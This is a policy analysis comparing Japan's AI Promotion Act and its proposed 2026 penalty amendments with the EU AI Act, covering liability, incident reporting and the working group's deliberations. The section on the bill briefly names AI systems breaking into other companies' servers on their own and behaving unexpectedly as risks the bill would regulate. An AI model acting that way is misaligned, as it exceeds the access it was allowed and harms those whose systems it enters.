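Most of the pressures that Yoshinaga describes depend on a company's ties to Japan. She argues that foreign companies could also face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight if they ignore guidelines, but she gives no example. Google has much to lose in Japan, and its filing under the intellectual property code fits her argument. A developer with no Japanese office, public contracts or seat on a government commission has far less reason to cooperate, even if many people in Japan use its model.

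According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese company SB Intuitions told the working group that if rules did not reach services supplied from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. Amber V found similar doubts among Japanese internet users about whether large overseas companies would follow the intellectual property code. Neither is evidence that foreign companies behave worse, and the working group's outline does not specify whether the companies that ignored the Article 16 inquiries were foreign or Japanese.

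Procurement is the exception, because foreign suppliers must meet the same conditions as Japanese ones to win a government contract. However, those conditions apply only to companies that seek such contracts.

### What a power to fine adds

Japan and the EU differ most clearly in how they treat companies that ignore requests for information. A developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request from the European Commission, but a company in Japan faces no fine for ignoring an Article 16 inquiry. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI models, and that only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Japan's AI Safety Institute has no enforcement powers.

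The EU's rules are therefore legally enforceable, but it is too early to tell whether they can be enforced in practice. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only a few months, and most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Companies may change their conduct to avoid a large fine, or they may doubt that the Commission will ever impose one.

Binding laws also rely a good deal on companies' honesty. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation across their sample, and 90 of them involved companies or agencies assessing themselves. Even the EU doesn't require the developers of the most capable models, or the seller of the hiring tool in Munich, to bring in an outside tester.

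Disclosure of training data may be the best direct comparison. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Japan invites them to disclose similar information. If companies publish as much in Japan as in Europe, voluntary rules will appear to have worked, though the EU law may be partly responsible because companies can reuse their EU summaries in Japan with little extra work.

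## Who answers for harm, and the 2026 plan for penalties

A company is accountable for harm if it must explain the harm to someone who can impose consequences on it. Rules on accountability therefore need to specify who must explain, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor or never comes. Defenders of Japan's approach rely on the premise that existing laws cover the main risks of AI. If they are right, those laws should already specify all three for most of the harm that AI causes.

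If a hiring tool in Osaka marks down women, the employer has to answer for it under the Equal Employment Opportunity Act. The law has gaps when a rejected applicant tries to hold the company that made the tool responsible.

### Compensation

To claim damages from the seller, the applicant would normally rely on Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, under which anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights must pay for the resulting loss. She would have to prove that the seller was negligent, meaning roughly that it could have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable care to avoid it. She would also have to prove that this negligence caused her loss.

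Both are difficult. The seller itself may not know why the tool ranked her last. The fault could lie with the seller, an employer that misused the tool or, if the seller built it on another company's model, that model's developer. The companies hold the test results and training records that might settle the matter. Habuka conceded in his 2023 paper for CSIS that AI output is unpredictable and its causes are hard to identify.

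Under Japan's Product Liability Act, victims don't have to prove negligence, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which excludes software supplied on its own, as Habuka also conceded. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could sue the manufacturer under the Act even if the defect was in the robot's software, but someone harmed by an online chatbot could not use the Act. METI issued guidance on civil liability for AI in 2026, but the guidance does not bind judges, and only parliament can change the Act's definition of a product.

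The EU has closed this gap with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely.

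This helps people who suffer physical or psychological injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. It does not help the rejected applicant in Munich, because discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, and gave discrimination in recruitment as one of its examples, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU is therefore well ahead of Japan on injuries caused by software, but much less so on discrimination, where victims in both places depend mainly on equality law and a claim against the employer.

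### Reporting incidents

An incident report does not compensate anyone, but it tells an authority what went wrong while there is still time to prevent a repeat. Schwab and colleagues judge a reporting duty by its addressee, its trigger, its deadline and the consequence of staying silent. The EU AI Act contains two such duties:

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports to whom | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
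| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days at most, 10 after a death and 2 for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Consequence | Penalties set by each member state | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

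Once the high-risk rules apply, the seller in Munich may have to report that its tool discriminated against women, because a breach of fundamental rights law counts as a serious incident.

Schwab and colleagues found two provisions on incident reporting in Japan, both in the government's procurement rules. A supplier that hid an incident might lose the government as a customer. The seller in Osaka, whose customer is a private employer, does not have to report incidents to anyone.

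The government can still look into a case under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but only after it learns of the problem from someone else. Article 16 also refers to cases where people's rights have already been infringed. According to 日本時事新聞, at the first meeting of the working group that reviewed the Act in 2026, one member asked whether officials could use Article 16 to demand a report when harm was only likely.

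### Who commented on the 2025 law

Before the government drafted the AI Promotion Act, its expert panels invited comments on their interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. They received 4,557, according to the panels' secretariat in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). About 93% came from 1,868 people whom the secretariat counted as individuals, and the other 340 from 38 organisations. The organisations included the newspaper publishers' association, the national association of consumer affairs advisers, and groups representing the recording industry and people who work in animation and film.

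The total shows that many people cared about the law, but not how many wanted binding rules. Some groups had stated their position elsewhere. In July 2024 the newspaper publishers complained that AI search services were using their articles without permission and asked the government to review copyright law. They wanted a right they could enforce themselves, which a "comply or explain" code does not give them.

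Business was more satisfied. The Japan Association of New Economy supported the draft and called for a system that encourages innovation. It also argued that many Japanese companies hesitate to use AI because its quality is unreliable, so making it safer was urgent if more of them were to adopt it. That argument fits poorly with the premise that rules mainly hold innovation back.

Consumers also had limited representation on the study group. The attendance list in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) includes the deputy head of the consumer advisers' education institute, alongside people from Fujitsu, NEC and the software industry's association.

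### How binding rules fell out of favour

The idea of penalties for powerful AI predates the AI Promotion Act. In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor working with the governing Liberal Democratic Party published a proposal for regulating "frontier" models, the most capable ones. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) pointed to a gap in existing law. Industry-specific statutes govern companies that offer or use AI services, but none governs the developer of the underlying model. The paper proposed "co-regulation", in which the law gives private companies an explicit part in the rules. The software industry group BSA (2024) supported the proposal's aims.

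In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team considered when guidelines are enough and when laws are needed. Its paper discussed developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately from the companies that provide or use it. It also had sections on AI that criminals are likely to misuse, on disinformation and on intellectual property.

By December the official position had moved towards voluntary action. The interim report recommended a law that would let the government ask companies in Japan and abroad for information, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). But it warned that excessive regulation could obstruct innovation, and said the law should regulate only matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. The final version of February 2025 kept the focus on inquiries, guidance and advice. Its official summary also called on the government to keep examining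 the system to deal with future risks.

The principle in the December report was reasonable, but it left open how anyone would know that voluntary action had failed. The AI Promotion Act gave officials no power to compel companies to provide that information.

### The working group of 2026

The Cabinet Office's working group first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had written the 2024 proposal and sat on the panels behind the 2025 interim report. The other four include the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, but nobody from a consumer organisation.

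Members disagreed about how far a new law should go. According to 日本時事新聞, one said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others, and the time might have come to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that industry statutes apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs the development and testing of models. Others warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules covered them.

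On 11 November the Cabinet Office proposed limiting any new binding rules to certain specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

The outline that followed on 18 November identified the specified risks as people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI systems behaving unexpectedly and causing serious disruption. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group thought it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting it. But the group accepted that existing law could not deal with these risks.

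That concession casts doubt on the premise that existing laws cover the main risks. In early 2025, the government's advisers were willing to rely on those laws and on voluntary cooperation. Less than two years later, an official group found the laws inadequate for the most severe risks.

### What the bill would require

A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the government, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. According to a Kyodo news agency report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, companies would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and prevent them from breaking into other companies' servers on their own.

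If the government thought a company's safeguards were inadequate, it would proceed in stages:

1. It would recommend improvements.
2. If the company ignored the recommendation, it would issue an order.
3. If the company disobeyed the order, it could impose a penalty.

The working group calls this an indirect penalty because the company is punished for defying the government, not for its poor safeguards. The November outline also provides for penalties when a company breaks its duty to report, but does not make clear whether they apply to a company that keeps quiet about an incident before anyone asks. This matters because the government cannot recommend improvements after an incident it does not know about.

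Indirect penalties give companies a chance to correct mistakes, and they suit a field in which nobody is yet sure which safeguards are adequate. But they are weak against sudden harm. A developer could neglect its safeguards, suffer a catastrophic failure and then obey every instruction without facing any penalty under this law. Members of the working group had raised two possible remedies: emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that threaten public safety.

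*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) put the maximum penalties at a fine of 100 million yen, about $628,000, and one year in prison. These amounts remain unconfirmed, because neither Jiji Press nor the Kyodo report gives any figures and the outline of 18 November set none. If they are correct, the fine would mean little to the largest developers, though a prison sentence or a public order might worry their managers more.

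The bill would cover foreign companies whose services are used to a certain extent by people in Japan. The working group reasoned that these services can cause harm in Japan wherever the provider is based. It has not explained how Japan would collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets in the country. The government may also be unable to identify the developer of a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are free to download.

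Companies that only build someone else's model into their products would have lighter duties or none. The group thought it made sense for the original provider to take the safety measures, and was also considering exempting specialised services that pose little risk by design. Users would face no penalties under the bill.

The level of performance at which the duties would begin is not yet fixed. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶. A member of the group argued that Japan should also measure what models can do, because developers will need less computation over time to reach the same ability. The November outline would give Japan's AI Safety Institute a larger role, but the group has not said whether the institute's findings would trigger the duties.

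The government aims to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament. Faisal expects the submission in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI and OpenAI kept their submissions confidential. 日本時事新聞 summarised three of the others.

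Anthropic's Japanese company wanted the binding rules to cover only developers of the most advanced models, and to require them to report serious incidents and submit a risk report every six months. It also asked that a single evaluation and a single report be accepted in every country, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process satisfy the new Japanese reporting duty. Habuka hoped Japan would help to create this interoperability, and companies have a stronger reason to want it once reporting is compulsory.

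Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any requirement on companies before they release a model. It wanted incident reports to follow Japan's existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover only events that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its models' weights.

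SB Intuitions asked the government to demand no more information than it needs and to protect trade secrets.

The group took something from each of them. It promised to align the rules with those abroad, avoid duplicate reporting and handle confidential information with care. Its position on scope is closer to Anthropic's than to Google's. It also wants officials to be able to collect information when serious harm may be about to happen as well as afterwards, which goes further than Google wanted. Reporting only actual damage would be too late for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

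### How close this comes to the EU AI Act

The bill's nearest European counterpart is the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both target a small number of powerful models and require safeguards and incident reports. But the European Commission can fine a company for breaking a safety duty, whereas Japan would first have to issue a recommendation, then an order, and then show that the company had disobeyed. The Commission's maximum fine also rises with a company's turnover, so for a large developer it is far higher than the reported Japanese maximum.

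The bill has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk category. A tool that ranks job applicants is unlikely to be capable of a major cyberattack, and the bill's specified risks do not include discrimination. The seller in Osaka would therefore not have to give anyone an explanation under the amended Act, even if its tool marked down thousands of women. The women would still bring their claims mainly against employers, who may know very little about how the software works.

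There is a case for limiting the law to a few developers. Such a law would cost ordinary companies nothing, and it would address the severe risks, for which Wang and Yokoyama thought voluntary compliance least adequate. But it would only define what powerful developers owe the state. Victims would gain no new right to evidence or compensation, and the Product Liability Act would still exclude software supplied on its own.

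### Failure or planned revision

Critics can read the bill as an admission that soft law failed. After some companies declined to cooperate with inquiries, the working group turned to compulsory reports, orders and penalties, which critics had said were missing.

Defenders can reply that agile governance did what METI designed it to do. The Act provides for its own review, and the outline came less than fifteen months after the Act took full effect. The outline also meets the condition set in the 2024 interim report, because the companies' refusals showed where voluntary action could not be relied on. The indirect penalty resembles METI's 2022 model, which reserved its heaviest sanctions for companies that refused to cooperate.

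The two readings are compatible. Voluntary cooperation failed with some companies, and the government is using the review process to respond. But the defenders' case is weaker on speed, because three of the working group's members proposed binding rules for frontier models in February 2024, and Japan took nearly three years to return to the idea.

Besides the evaluation of the Act, the group cited two reasons for the change: growing fears about misuse of AI since the start of 2026, and the laws already in force in California and the EU. Because METI's own experts had proposed strict liability and help for victims five years earlier, a planned review could also have considered compensation and discrimination, but the November outline covers neither.
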